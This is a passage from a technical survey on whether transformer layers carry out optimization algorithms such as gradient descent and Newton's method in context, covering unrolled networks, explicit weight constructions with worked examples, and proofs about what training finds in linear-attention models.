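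The experiments narrow the gap somewhat. In a 16-layer network with free weights, Chen and colleagues found that both relations held more closely in deeper layers. When they imposed the coupling from the start, the final accuracy stayed the same but the inner layers gave better estimates. Evidently, two networks can reach the same final accuracy but differ in how much their intermediate states look like partial solutions. However, they trained these networks in stages, which may itself have encouraged the steady improvement from layer to layer, so I would not read too much into that improvement.

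The vanishing threshold shows that training can also change which problem the network solves. In ISTA the threshold comes from $\lambda$, and for a fixed $\lambda$ the algorithm converges to the minimizer of $E$, which generally differs from $z^*$. A network that has to converge to $z^*$ must therefore shrink its threshold to zero. In *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019) trained on $E$ itself, without target codes. They proved that if the parameters converge and the outputs converge to the minimizer of $E$ for all inputs in a suitably scaled set, then $W_k$ must approach a multiple of $D^\top$, with the threshold tied to the same step size. The late layers are then ISTA steps with a learned step size, and a 40-layer network on a small problem behaved as predicted.

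A variant called ALISTA fixes its matrix in advance by another criterion and learns only step sizes and thresholds. According to *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025), it converges exponentially when trained on target codes, but it did not converge in the experiments of Ablin and colleagues, which used $E$ as the training loss. How closely the trained layers follow the gradient therefore depends on the training loss. Regression transformers train on the true answer to the query, so they are more like the networks of Chen and colleagues. One might expect their late layers to make corrections that vanish at the right answer but are not gradients of the in-context loss. Both theorems concern the limit of many layers and place almost no constraint on the first few, where most of LISTA's speed-up occurs.

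### Learned step sizes and a loss that rises midway

Takabe and Wadayama (2020), in *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step*, gave training much less freedom. They kept the exact gradient of a least-squares problem and learned only the step sizes $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_T$. The learned values zigzagged between large and small, which looks odd until one follows the error. In a direction with curvature $a$, $T$ steps multiply the error by

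$$(1-\gamma_1 a)(1-\gamma_2 a)\cdots(1-\gamma_T a).$$

Good step sizes make this product small for every curvature between the smallest, $m$, and the largest, $M$. The choice with the best worst-case guarantee is a set known as Chebyshev steps,

$$\gamma_t = \Big[\tfrac{M+m}{2} + \tfrac{M-m}{2}\cos\tfrac{(2t-1)\pi}{2T}\Big]^{-1}, \qquad t = 1, \dots, T,$$

and the learned step sizes, sorted by size, lay close to it. Their order makes no difference to the final error, because the factors can be multiplied in any order. The zigzag depended on the starting values and on the practice of adding one step at a time during training.

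This freedom allows a step to raise the loss on the way to an exact solution. Suppose a quadratic loss has curvatures 1 and 10 and the starting error is $(1, 1)$, so the loss is $\tfrac12(1 + 10) = 5.5$. A gradient step of size 1 multiplies the first error by $1 - 1 = 0$ and the second by $1 - 10 = -9$. The error becomes $(0, -9)$ and the loss rises to $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 \cdot 81 = 405$. A step of size 0.1 then multiplies the second error by $1 - 1 = 0$, which solves the problem exactly.

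| Step sizes | Loss at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 0.1 | 5.5 | 405 | 0 |
| 0.1, then 1 | 5.5 | 0.405 | 0 |

Both rows are gradient descent, and a training loss on the final answer does not distinguish them. A transformer's layers could therefore be iterations of an optimizer even if the in-context loss rises between two of them. Finding some function that decreases across the layers does not establish the claim either, because any path goes downhill on some function. But gradient descent does predict the intermediate state, so someone who knew the two step sizes could have predicted the 405.

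The falling loss in the second row doesn't show robustness either. Suppose a disturbance adds 0.1 to the error in the steep direction between the two steps. The last step in the first row removes this added error completely, but the last step in the second row turns it into $-0.9$, and the final loss is 4.05.

Both schedules also depend on the curvatures they were designed for. If the larger curvature is 12 instead of 10, the loss starts at 6.5 and ends at about 29 in either order, because the two steps multiply the error in the steep direction by $(1-12)(1-1.2) = 2.2$. Learned step sizes have a milder form of this problem. In one six-step experiment with curvatures from 1 to 9, Takabe and Wadayama's learned steps did better than Chebyshev steps on the curvatures most common in the data, but in the worst direction they left 7.4% of the error, against 2.9% for Chebyshev steps and 26% for the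 best constant step. Step sizes stored in a transformer would also risk doing poorly on curvatures they weren't fitted to.

Better step sizes are unlikely to explain the accuracy that Fu and colleagues observed in 12-layer transformers on badly conditioned prompts. With a condition number of 100, Takabe and Wadayama's formula guarantees that twelve Chebyshev steps leave at most 18% of the error, compared with 79% for twelve steps of the best constant size. That is a large improvement, but still far from the transformers' accuracy.

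### Layers that reach the answer only at the end

Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023), in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, went to the other extreme and let training choose the direction of each step as well. Layer $l$ of their toy network computes

$$y_l = y_{l-1} - \mathrm{MLP}_l(y_{l-1}, x),$$

where $\mathrm{MLP}_l$ is a small feed-forward network that takes the place of the gradient. This is the additive update of the residual stream. The training loss was the distance between the last output and the solution of a least-squares problem. On the test problem that they plot, the estimate wandered about, sometimes in opposite directions, and jumped close to the solution in the last one or two layers. When they added noise at the third step, gradient descent recovered, but the network finished further from the solution than it had started.

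One plotted problem does not show how common this is, but the cause is general. The loss had no term for the intermediate outputs, so nothing in training pushed each of them to be better than the last. In the two-step example, the loss and the step sizes determine every intermediate state, including the bad one. The network has the outward form of an optimizer, but knowing the objective does not help to predict its path.

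Hadou and colleagues repaired the network by adding constraints to training. On average, each layer had to shrink either the distance to the solution or the length of the gradient by a set fraction. They also added noise between the layers to keep each step from relying on the exact path before it. The constrained network then recovered from the disturbance. A layer can still fail to make progress on some problems. If each of 24 layers independently makes progress with probability 95%, all of them do so only 29% of the time. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) proves that these failures need not accumulate, because later layers shrink the errors that earlier ones introduce.

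Researchers differ somewhat on how to describe a network produced by ordinary, unconstrained training. Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in their review *Algorithm Unrolling*, call it a parameter-optimized algorithm and count interpretability among its main advantages. Ben Sahel, Bryan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging*, are more cautious. They write that trained unrolled networks no longer explicitly solve the optimization problem they are based on, and that performance suffers if, for instance, the images come from a microscope with a substantially different blur. But they also describe a LISTA-based network whose learned filters resembled the microscope's blur, as expected from the algorithm, and report that unrolled networks handle new kinds of specimen better than generic networks do.

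Monga and colleagues' description seems right when training adjusts only step sizes, but hard to defend for Hadou and colleagues' toy network. LISTA falls somewhere in between. A transformer layer is less constrained than any of these, and its designers did not start from an optimizer, so its additive form is weak evidence about what it computes.

### Running a trained solver for longer

An ordinary optimizer can keep running if its answer is not yet good enough. Gregor and LeCun warned that LISTA is not guaranteed to keep improving its answer beyond the number of steps it was trained for. Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, tested this on networks that reconstruct medical scans from incomplete measurements. These networks typically have 5 to 10 steps, and here every step used the same learned block. Running the block for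 more or fewer steps than in training made the images markedly worse. *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (2022) also reports that unrolled networks perform worse when run for extra iterations.

An eleventh application of the block may spoil the image, even though it is the same operation as the first ten, because training only required a good image after, say, ten applications. It did not require the block to leave a good image unchanged. Learned step sizes carry less risk, because the exact gradient is zero at the solution, so a step of any size leaves the solution unchanged. When Takabe and Wadayama repeated their learned sequence of 15 steps, the error kept falling, though more slowly than with Chebyshev steps.

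Gilton and colleagues removed the problem by training a deep equilibrium model, whose output is a fixed point of the block, meaning an image the block leaves unchanged. The loss measures the quality of that fixed point, so users can stop early to save time or continue for a better image. *i-DEQ* (2026) still describes such models as hard to deploy, partly because reaching the fixed point takes many iterations.

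A looped transformer trained with a fixed number of passes is in the same position as the unrolled scanner networks. If extra passes make its answers worse, it may still have been running an iterative algorithm during the number of passes used in training. The same caution applies to extra inner steps in test-time-training layers, which update a small set of weights by gradient descent as they process the input. Continued improvement would be more informative, because a loss at one fixed depth does not train the model to improve beyond that depth.

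## Weights that make an attention layer take a gradient step

Each layer of an unrolled network is designed to fit a particular algorithm. An attention layer's form is already fixed, so only the choice of weights can make it carry out a step of an algorithm. A single linear attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on least squares, with weights simple enough to write down in full.

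### Moving the targets instead of the weights

One gradient step on the mean squared error over $N$ examples changes the weights $W$ of a linear model by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

Replacing each target $y_i$ with $y_i - \Delta W x_i$ has the same effect on the loss as changing the weights, so the layer only has to add $-\Delta W x_j$ to the target stored in token $j$. Written out, this is

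$$-\Delta W x_j = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (Wx_i - y_i)\,(x_i^\top x_j).$$

Each term is the product of the residual of example $i$, the input of example $i$ and the input of token $j$. Linear attention also adds up products of a value, a key and a query. The layer therefore takes a gradient step if its values are residuals and its keys and queries are inputs.

Von Oswald and colleagues put each example in a single token, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$, and write the layer as

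$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^N (W_V e_i)(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j),$$

where the projection matrix $P$ maps the result of attention back into the residual stream. Their weights are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I.$$

The key and query matrices keep the input and discard the target. The value matrix turns $(x_i, y_i)$ into $(0,\, W_0x_i - y_i)$, where $W_0$ is the starting weight of the implicit linear model and is the same for every prompt. The projection sets the step size. Substituting these matrices into the layer gives $(x_j, y_j) \leftarrow (x_j,\, y_j - \Delta W x_j)$, as required.

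The query token starts as $(x_{\text{query}}, -W_0x_{\text{query}})$. Each layer subtracts the change in a token's prediction, $\Delta W x$, from its target entry. For an example token, this leaves the part of the target not yet predicted. The query token has no target, so its entry becomes $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_{\text{query}}$, the negative of the new prediction, and the readout multiplies it by $-1$.

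A second layer with the same matrices takes a second gradient step. Its value matrix still contains the old $W_0$, but the targets have moved, and

$$W_0x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i) = (W_0 + \Delta W)x_i - y_i,$$

which is the residual of the updated model. One set of weights therefore works at every depth, and a looped transformer could run the whole algorithm.

### A worked example

Take the context $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the query 3, a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2. The examples lie on the line $y = 2x$, so the right answer is 6. With two examples, $P$ multiplies by $0.2/2 = 0.1$.

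In the first layer the values are $-2$ and $-4$ and the keys are 1 and 2, so the sum of value times key is $-2 - 8 = -10$. The layer multiplies this sum by 0.1 and by each token's input, then adds the result to that token's entry. The two targets therefore fall by 1 and 2. The query's entry falls from 0 to $-3$, which the readout turns into a prediction of 3. In the second layer the sum is $-1 - 4 = -5$, so the query's entry falls by another 1.5 and the prediction becomes 4.5.

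| Layers | Implicit weight | Target in first token | Target in second token | Query entry | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

The loss has curvature $(1^2 + 2^2)/2 = 2.5$, so each step multiplies the residuals by $1 - 0.2 \times 2.5 = 0.5$. After $k$ layers the prediction is $6(1 - 2^{-k})$, which approaches 6.

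The construction also requires that no token attend to the query, because the sum runs over the context tokens only. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that this restriction is unnecessary if $W_0$ is close to zero, because the query's value is then close to zero too. That works for one layer, but in the second layer of the example the query's entry is already $-3$, and treating the query as another context example would lower the prediction to 1.8 instead of raising it to 4.5.

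A causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, causes a different error. The first token would attend only to itself, so its target would fall to 1.8 instead of 1. Even with the query excluded from the sum, the second prediction would be 4.74. That happens to be closer to 6, but it doesn't come from a gradient descent step on the full set of examples.

The weights also contain $1/N$, so they are set for a particular prompt length. If the same two examples appeared five times each, every layer would multiply the error by $1 - 0.1 \times 25 = -1.5$, and the predictions would diverge.

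Ordinary prompts put inputs and targets in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues show that one extra attention layer, linear or softmax, can use position information to copy each target into the token of its input. This requires each input token to attend to the token after it, which a causal mask blocks, so a causal model would have to copy each input into the token of its target instead.

### Several layers for one step

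The construction of Akyürek and colleagues uses softmax attention, a causal mask and separate tokens for inputs and targets, all of which are standard in language models. The price is depth. They define four basic operations (copying entries between tokens, multiplying, dividing, and adding linear combinations), show that a single transformer layer can perform any one of them, and then write gradient descent as a program. A step on one example runs as follows:

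1. Copy the input $x$ into the token that holds its target $y$.
2. Compute the prediction $w^\top x$.
3. Subtract $y$ to get the residual.
4. Multiply the residual by $x$.
5. Write the current weights $w$ into the token.
6. Add the term for the penalty on large weights.
7. Subtract the scaled gradient from $w$ to get the new weights $w'$.
8. Copy $w'$ into the query token.
9. Multiply $w'$ by the query input to get the prediction.

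With one layer per operation, this takes nine layers, and the number of layers needed for a pass through $n$ examples is proportional to $n$. The algorithm also differs from full-batch gradient descent because it updates the weights after each example. In the worked example, one pass that subtracts 0.2 times each example's residual times its input ends with a weight of 1.68 and a prediction of 5.04, while a single full-batch step gives a prediction of 3.

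Much of the extra depth comes from the way this construction multiplies. In linear attention, multiplication is built in. Akyürek and colleagues use softmax attention only to move information, and they leave the products to the feed-forward network, whose activation function is GeLU, a smooth relative of $\max(0, x)$. Near zero, GeLU curves like a parabola, so

$$xy \approx \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\big(\mathrm{GeLU}(x+y) - \mathrm{GeLU}(x) - \mathrm{GeLU}(y)\big).$$

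The formula gives 0.0099 for $0.1 \times 0.1$, but only 0.34 for $1 \times 1$. The network therefore has to shrink its numbers before multiplying them and scale the product back up afterwards. The step is never exact, but the network can make the error as small as the precision of its arithmetic allows.

In Akyürek and colleagues' construction for a gradient step, the hidden vectors have a size proportional to the input dimension $d$. Their construction for exact ridge regression needs hidden vectors of size proportional to $d^2$ because they have to hold a $d \times d$ matrix.

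### Other losses and small neural networks

Linear attention is suited to squared error because the derivative of that loss is just the residual. For a general loss $\ell$, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell'(w^\top x_i, y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative with respect to the prediction. The layer therefore needs a way to compute $\ell'$. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, replace the softmax with $\max(0, \cdot)$, known as ReLU, divided by the number of tokens. Every token holds a copy of the current weights $w$ alongside its input and target. The query supplies $w$ and the key supplies $x_i$ and $y_i$, so each head can compute the ReLU of any weighted sum of $w^\top x_i$, $y_i$ and a constant. Adding up several heads approximates $\ell'$.

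For squared error, two heads give the derivative exactly, because $\max(0, r) - \max(0, -r) = r$. A few heads also suffice for the Huber loss, because it is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so its derivative consists of straight pieces. The derivative of the logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no labels, is a smooth curve, and the bound on the number of heads grows roughly like $1/\epsilon^2$ for an approximation error of $\epsilon$.

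With these heads, $L + 1$ layers approximate $L$ steps of gradient descent on any suitable convex loss. Small errors in the steps add up but are not amplified, because a gradient step on a convex loss does not move two nearby estimates further apart if the learning rate is small enough. The construction has no causal mask, and its token vectors have dimension proportional to $d$. An extra entry in each vector marks whether the token is an example or the query.

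Bai and colleagues also cover the lasso, which is regression with an absolute-value penalty on the weights. In their construction, the attention part of a transformer layer takes the gradient step, and the feed-forward part applies a soft threshold, using at most two hidden units per regression weight. Together, the two parts perform one iteration of the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA).

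The method extends to gradient descent on a neural network with one hidden layer, whose weights the transformer stores and updates while processing the prompt. Each gradient step takes two transformer layers. The loss is no longer convex, so errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the guarantee is much weaker.

Bai and colleagues also construct a transformer that uses the prompt's labels to select between two losses built into its weights. One attention layer with six heads checks whether all the labels are 0 or 1. If they are, the transformer performs logistic regression. On prompts with continuous labels, it performs least squares with high probability. The prompt cannot select a loss that the weights do not already contain.

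### Curved relationships

The same construction can fit curves if a feed-forward network comes before the attention layer. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that if the network replaces each input $x$ with features $m(x)$, the attention layer takes a gradient step on the error of $Wm(x_i)$. The query-key product becomes $k(x, x') = m(x)^\top m(x')$, a similarity measure called a kernel.

An attention layer can also compute a kernel directly, by applying a nonlinear function to its query-key products. The update to the prediction function $f$ is then

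$$f(x) \leftarrow f(x) - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\,k(x_i, x).$$

This is functional gradient descent, which adjusts a whole function instead of a list of weights. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) credit Cheng, Chen and Sra with showing in 2023 that transformers can perform it.

Suppose the examples are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$, from the curve $y = x^2$, and the query is 3. The best straight line through the origin predicts 5.4, so the original construction can do no better with any number of layers. A layer that squares its query-key products computes similarities of 9 and 36 between the query and the two examples. With $\eta/N = 1/17$, its first step predicts $(1 \times 9 + 4 \times 36)/17 = 9$, which is correct.

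This derivation again requires that each input and its target share a token and that the query is left out of the sum. The kernel must also suit the data. Ordinary softmax attention doesn't quite match the formula because it divides by a total that differs from token to token.

### Newton steps

Iterative Newton improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$, which seems to require storing a $d \times d$ matrix. Fu and colleagues avoid this by storing the vector $Mx_t$ next to $x_t$ in each token. With $x_t$ as the query and $Mx_j$ as both key and value, attention computes

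$$\sum_j Mx_j\,(Mx_j)^\top x_t = MSMx_t,$$

since $M$ is symmetric. The layer subtracts half of this from $Mx_t$, and the feed-forward network doubles the result, which leaves $(2M - MSM)x_t$. That is one Newton update in one layer, with vectors of a length proportional to $d$. The proof uses ReLU attention without a causal mask and keeps inputs and targets in separate tokens. It needs three layers to set up the first estimate and five to read out the prediction, or $k + 8$ layers for $k$ updates.

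In the worked example, $S = 5$. If the first estimate of its inverse is 0.1, the prediction starts at 3, the same as after one gradient step. Three Newton updates then give 4.5, 5.625 and 5.977, while three more gradient steps give 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625. But three Newton updates take 11 layers in this construction, and 11 layers of plain gradient descent would reach 5.997. Newton's method becomes more accurate at the twelfth layer in this example, and its advantage is much larger on badly conditioned problems.

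Giannou and colleagues run Iterative Newton with linear attention, using two heads per layer and no mask. Their construction needs $T + 3$ layers for $T$ updates and vectors of length $4d + 3$. Unlike an ordinary prompt, the input contains three copies of the identity matrix, and the query input is spread across the tokens, one entry per token.

Transformers can also carry out Newton's method for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The curvature of this loss changes as the regression weights change, so every step must compute a new curvature matrix, invert it and choose a step size. Linear attention multiplies the matrices, and ReLU feed-forward networks approximate the remaining functions. Each step takes at least 11 layers, plus two for every round of the matrix inversion. The bound on the width grows like $1/\epsilon^4$, where $\epsilon$ is the error of a single step,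 and the final regression weights are accurate only to about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Making them ten times as accurate therefore multiplies the bound by 100 million.

### A loss that fits the softmax

The constructions so far either remove the softmax or use it only to choose which token to copy from. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, chose a loss for which the softmax itself does the work. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and each example enters as the product $z_i = y_ix_i$. The loss is

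$$L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\theta^\top z_i},$$

which is strictly the exponential loss, although some theorists file it under logistic regression. Dividing its gradient by the loss gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta^\top z_j}}\,z_i.$$

The fractions are softmax weights, so a single head with query $-\theta$, keys $z_i$ and values $\alpha z_i$ takes an exact step of normalized gradient descent, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla L/L$. The current $\theta$ is stored in an extra token at the end, vectors have length $2d$, and a mask stops every token from attending to the last token.

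If $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, attention starting from $\theta = 0$ weights the examples equally and moves $\theta$ to 1.5. Attention then puts 82% of its weight on $z_1$, the example closer to being misclassified, and takes a step of length 1.18. A plain gradient step from the same point would have length 0.16, because the loss is already small. Zhang and Cao show that on linearly separable data, the direction of $\theta$ approaches the rule with the widest margin between the two classes, with an error that shrinks like one over the number of layers.

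This construction also avoids two weaknesses of the linear one. Its weights don't depend on the length of the prompt, because the softmax divides by the sum of its terms. It would also work with a causal mask, as long as the last token still didn't attend to itself, because only that token has to change.

### What a construction settles

| Construction | Algorithm | Tokens | Attention | Masking | Width | Layers |
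|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues | Gradient descent, squared error | Input and target together | Linear | Query hidden | $d + 1$ | 1 per step |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Gradient descent, one example at a time | Separate | Softmax | Causal | Order $d$ | 9 for one step |
| Bai and colleagues | Gradient descent, convex losses | Together, plus weights | ReLU | None | Order $d$ | $L + 1$ for $L$ steps |
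| Fu and colleagues | Iterative Newton | Separate | ReLU | None | Order $d$ | $k + 8$ for $k$ updates |
| Giannou and colleagues | Iterative Newton | Together, plus identity matrices | Linear | None | $4d + 3$ | $T + 3$ for $T$ updates |
| Giannou and colleagues | Newton's method, logistic loss | Specially prepared | Linear | None | Order $d/\epsilon^4$ | 11 or more per step |
| Zhang and Cao | Normalized gradient descent, exponential loss | Input times label, plus weights | Softmax | Last token hidden | $2d$ | 1 per step |

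The result in each row proves that the architecture can express the algorithm under the stated assumptions, but not that training finds such weights. The weights of real language models are far less sparse than these.

Although all these constructions are called transformers, the differences in their assumptions also matter. Language models usually combine softmax attention with a causal mask and receive each input and its target in separate tokens. Only the construction of Akyürek and colleagues has all these features, and it uses nine layers for a single example.

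The layer counts are upper bounds, and a better construction can lower them. Fu and colleagues note that an earlier construction used 13 layers for each Newton update. Theirs uses one layer per update plus eight for other steps, so 12 layers fit only four updates. Yet their trained 12-layer models were about as accurate as 21 updates. If those models run something like Newton's method, they don't run it the way the proof describes.

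Proofs that a network cannot run an algorithm would be more informative, but they are harder to obtain. Giannou and colleagues give an informal argument of this kind for linear attention. Each layer multiplies three quantities, so the highest power of the input matrix can at most triple per layer, reaching 3 after one layer and 9 after two. Iterative Newton stays within these limits, reaching powers 3 and 7 after one and two updates. A faster variant exceeds them, reaching 5 and 17, so a network with only linear attention can't perform one of its updates per layer.

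Two constructions of the same algorithm can also differ in where a test should look for the estimate. In Bai and colleagues' construction, every token contains the current weight vector, so a probe could read it from any of them, whereas in von Oswald and colleagues' construction no token contains it. Failing to find the weight vector would therefore be evidence against Bai and colleagues' construction, but not against gradient descent.

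## What training is proved to find in simplified models

For a single layer of linear attention, researchers have connected hand-built weights to training by proving that such weights minimize the training loss and that training reaches the minimum. Results for deeper networks are partial and usually depend on fixing most of the weights in advance.

### One layer, one step

In 2023, three groups analysed one layer of linear attention on regression prompts with Gaussian inputs, with each input and its target in a single token. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the training loss has a global minimum at which the layer predicts

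$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top A \Big(\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i\Big),$$

where the matrix $A$ is the same for every prompt. The bracket is the negative gradient of the in-context loss at $w = 0$, so the layer takes one gradient step from zero with $A$ as the preconditioner. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved a similar result for noisy targets. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* adds a proof that training arrives at the minimum.

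Mahankali and colleagues show why the layer that minimizes the training loss isn't a better predictor. For isotropic inputs, the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implicit weights and the ridge regression weights. The layer cannot match those weights, because ridge regression inverts a matrix that differs from prompt to prompt, and one linear attention layer can only multiply and add entries of the prompt. Of the weights the layer can produce, the closest on average are a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$. The proof uses the symmetry of the prompt distribution, in which rotating all the inputs or flipping the sign of every target gives an equally likely prompt.

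Mahankali and colleagues then replaced the linear targets with the outputs of randomly drawn neural networks. The layer that minimized the training loss still took one gradient step on linear least squares, possibly with a different learning rate. The in-context loss that the layer descends therefore depends more on the architecture than on the task, so it is hard to argue that training found the right objective.

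One step from zero is also a minimal form of gradient descent. The layer averages products of inputs and targets and multiplies the result by a stored matrix, which can be described without mentioning optimization. Calling this "descent" is informative only when later layers continue from the new estimate.

### What the preconditioner stores

If the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and the true weights have equal variance in every direction, the formula of Ahn and colleagues is

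$$A = \Big(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\Sigma + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}\, I\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the inputs. With long prompts this approaches $\Sigma^{-1}$, the usual correction for uneven curvature.

The other terms come from sampling error. Let $\hat\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ be the covariance of the examples in one prompt. The layer's implicit weights are then $A\hat\Sigma w$, so the ideal preconditioner would be $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$, which changes with every prompt. But the layer uses the same $A$ for every prompt, and the best fixed choice is $A = \mathbb{E}[\hat\Sigma]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\Sigma^2]^{-1}$. Sampling error raises the average of $\hat\Sigma^2$ above $\Sigma^2$, especially in short prompts, so the best layer takes a shorter step.

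Suppose two inputs have variances 100 and 1, and each prompt has 20 examples. On average, the layer recovers 91% of the weight in the steep, high-variance direction but only 16% in the flat, low-variance one. In the flat direction, chance correlations between the two inputs add an error with variance $100/20 = 5$ to a signal with variance of about 1, so discounting most of the measurement there minimizes the layer's error. With 1,000 examples per prompt, the figures rise to 99.8% and 91%. Ahn and colleagues compare this discounting to regularization.

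Mahankali and colleagues instead drew the true weights from a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, so that every direction contributes equally to the targets. The preconditioner is then exactly proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the prompt length affects only the learning rate. The preconditioner therefore depends on which tasks are likely as well as on the inputs.

For isotropic, noiseless data in $d$ dimensions, the learning rate is $n/(n+d+1)$, or 0.66 for 40 examples in 20 dimensions. The layer keeps this rate at test time, even when it no longer suits the prompt. With unlimited test examples, a step with a learning rate of 1 would be exact, but the layer would still predict only 66% of the right answer. In general, according to *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, the error above that of the best linear predictor shrinks at least as fast as $1/M + 1/N^2$, where $M$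 is the length of the test prompt and $N$ the length of the training prompts, so lengthening the test prompt reduces only the first term.

### Reaching the minimum, and leaving the training distribution

The convergence proof concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over infinitely many prompts. The loss isn't convex, because the prediction multiplies one set of weights by another. Gradient flow still reaches a global minimum if it starts from small, balanced weights with zeros in every block that the solution doesn't use. Those blocks stay at zero throughout training. The starting weights therefore already have the solution's pattern of zero blocks, and the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary random start.

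Like a stored learning rate, a fixed preconditioner becomes wrong when the covariance of the inputs changes. If all the inputs double, the layer predicts four times the right answer. Training on varied covariances doesn't fix this. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* gives an example in which each input's variance comes from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With very long prompts, the best $A$ is one third of the identity, which is right only for a direction with variance 3. On average, the layer predicts a third of the right answer. More training data would not help, because a single layer of linear attention cannot compute a new preconditioner from the prompt.

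### Several layers

For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues fixed all the weights except one matrix $A_l$ in each layer. Layer $l$ then takes a gradient step with $A_l$ as its preconditioner, whatever values training gives these matrices, so the theorems only concern the choice of preconditioners.

With two layers, isotropic data and symmetric matrices, some global minimum has diagonal $A_1$ and $A_2$, which amounts to a separate step size for each coordinate. The guarantee is weaker with more layers. Networks with $A_l = a_l\Sigma^{-1}$, where each $a_l$ is a number, can bring the gradient of the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. But a point with zero gradient may not be a minimum. For example, in a one-layer network with all its weights free, the gradient is also zero when every weight is zero, and that network predicts 0 for every query. Ahn and colleagues prove that the deeper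 loss can have several critical points, and they leave open whether the others correspond to similar algorithms.

They also studied networks in which each layer can transform the inputs. For isotropic data, the near-critical points then include GD++, the variant that von Oswald and colleagues fitted to their deeper models.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. Ahn and colleagues trained restricted three-layer networks on five-dimensional data, starting from random $A_l$. The loss fell almost to zero and the matrices approached multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$, which suggests that these points are minima. But a restricted network that solves the task must use preconditioned gradient descent, so the result does not show that an unrestricted one would learn that method.

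### Looped transformers

Looping leaves only one matrix to analyse, however many steps the network takes. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, applied one linear attention layer $L$ times, again with most weights fixed. They left free a vector $u$ as well as the matrix $A$, and proved that $u = 0$ at the global minimum. With $u = 0$, the training loss is

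$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I - A^{1/2}\hat\Sigma A^{1/2}\big)^{2L}\Big].$$

Each pass multiplies the remaining error by the bracketed term, and squaring the error doubles the exponent. If $\hat\Sigma$ always equalled $\Sigma$, then $A = \Sigma^{-1}$ would make the loss zero. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the minimum stays near $\Sigma^{-1}$ when prompts are long enough. For isotropic inputs, they go beyond finding a critical point and prove that gradient flow gets close to the minimum, because the gradient cannot vanish while the loss is still large.

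The theorem's condition for a "long enough" prompt is $8Ld^2/\sqrt n \le 2^{-2L}$, which requires about 17 trillion examples per prompt for five passes in ten dimensions. Even then, its bound allows $A$ to be up to five times too large. In the experiments, $A$ came close to the predicted value even with fewer examples than dimensions, so the condition seems to come from the method of proof.

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, point out that the theorem of Gatmiry and colleagues also doesn't show that looping helps, because a single gradient step already achieves a loss of order $d^2/n$, which is smaller than the loss the theorem guarantees after any number of passes. Using tighter estimates, Huang and colleagues prove that when the number of examples exceeds the dimension by logarithmic factors, and the number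 of passes grows like $\log d$, gradient flow brings the loss below anything a single pass can achieve. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) also avoids the exponential number of examples, for well-conditioned prompts, but its argument concerns what a looped network can compute rather than what training finds.

Looping reduces the error that mild shifts in variance cause when the preconditioner is fixed. If the variance in some direction is $r$ times its training value, each pass with $A = \Sigma^{-1}$ multiplies the error there by $1 - r$. The error shrinks whenever $r$ is between 0 and 2, the same range as in the generalization theorem of Gatmiry and colleagues.

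| Variance relative to training | Error after one pass | Error after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
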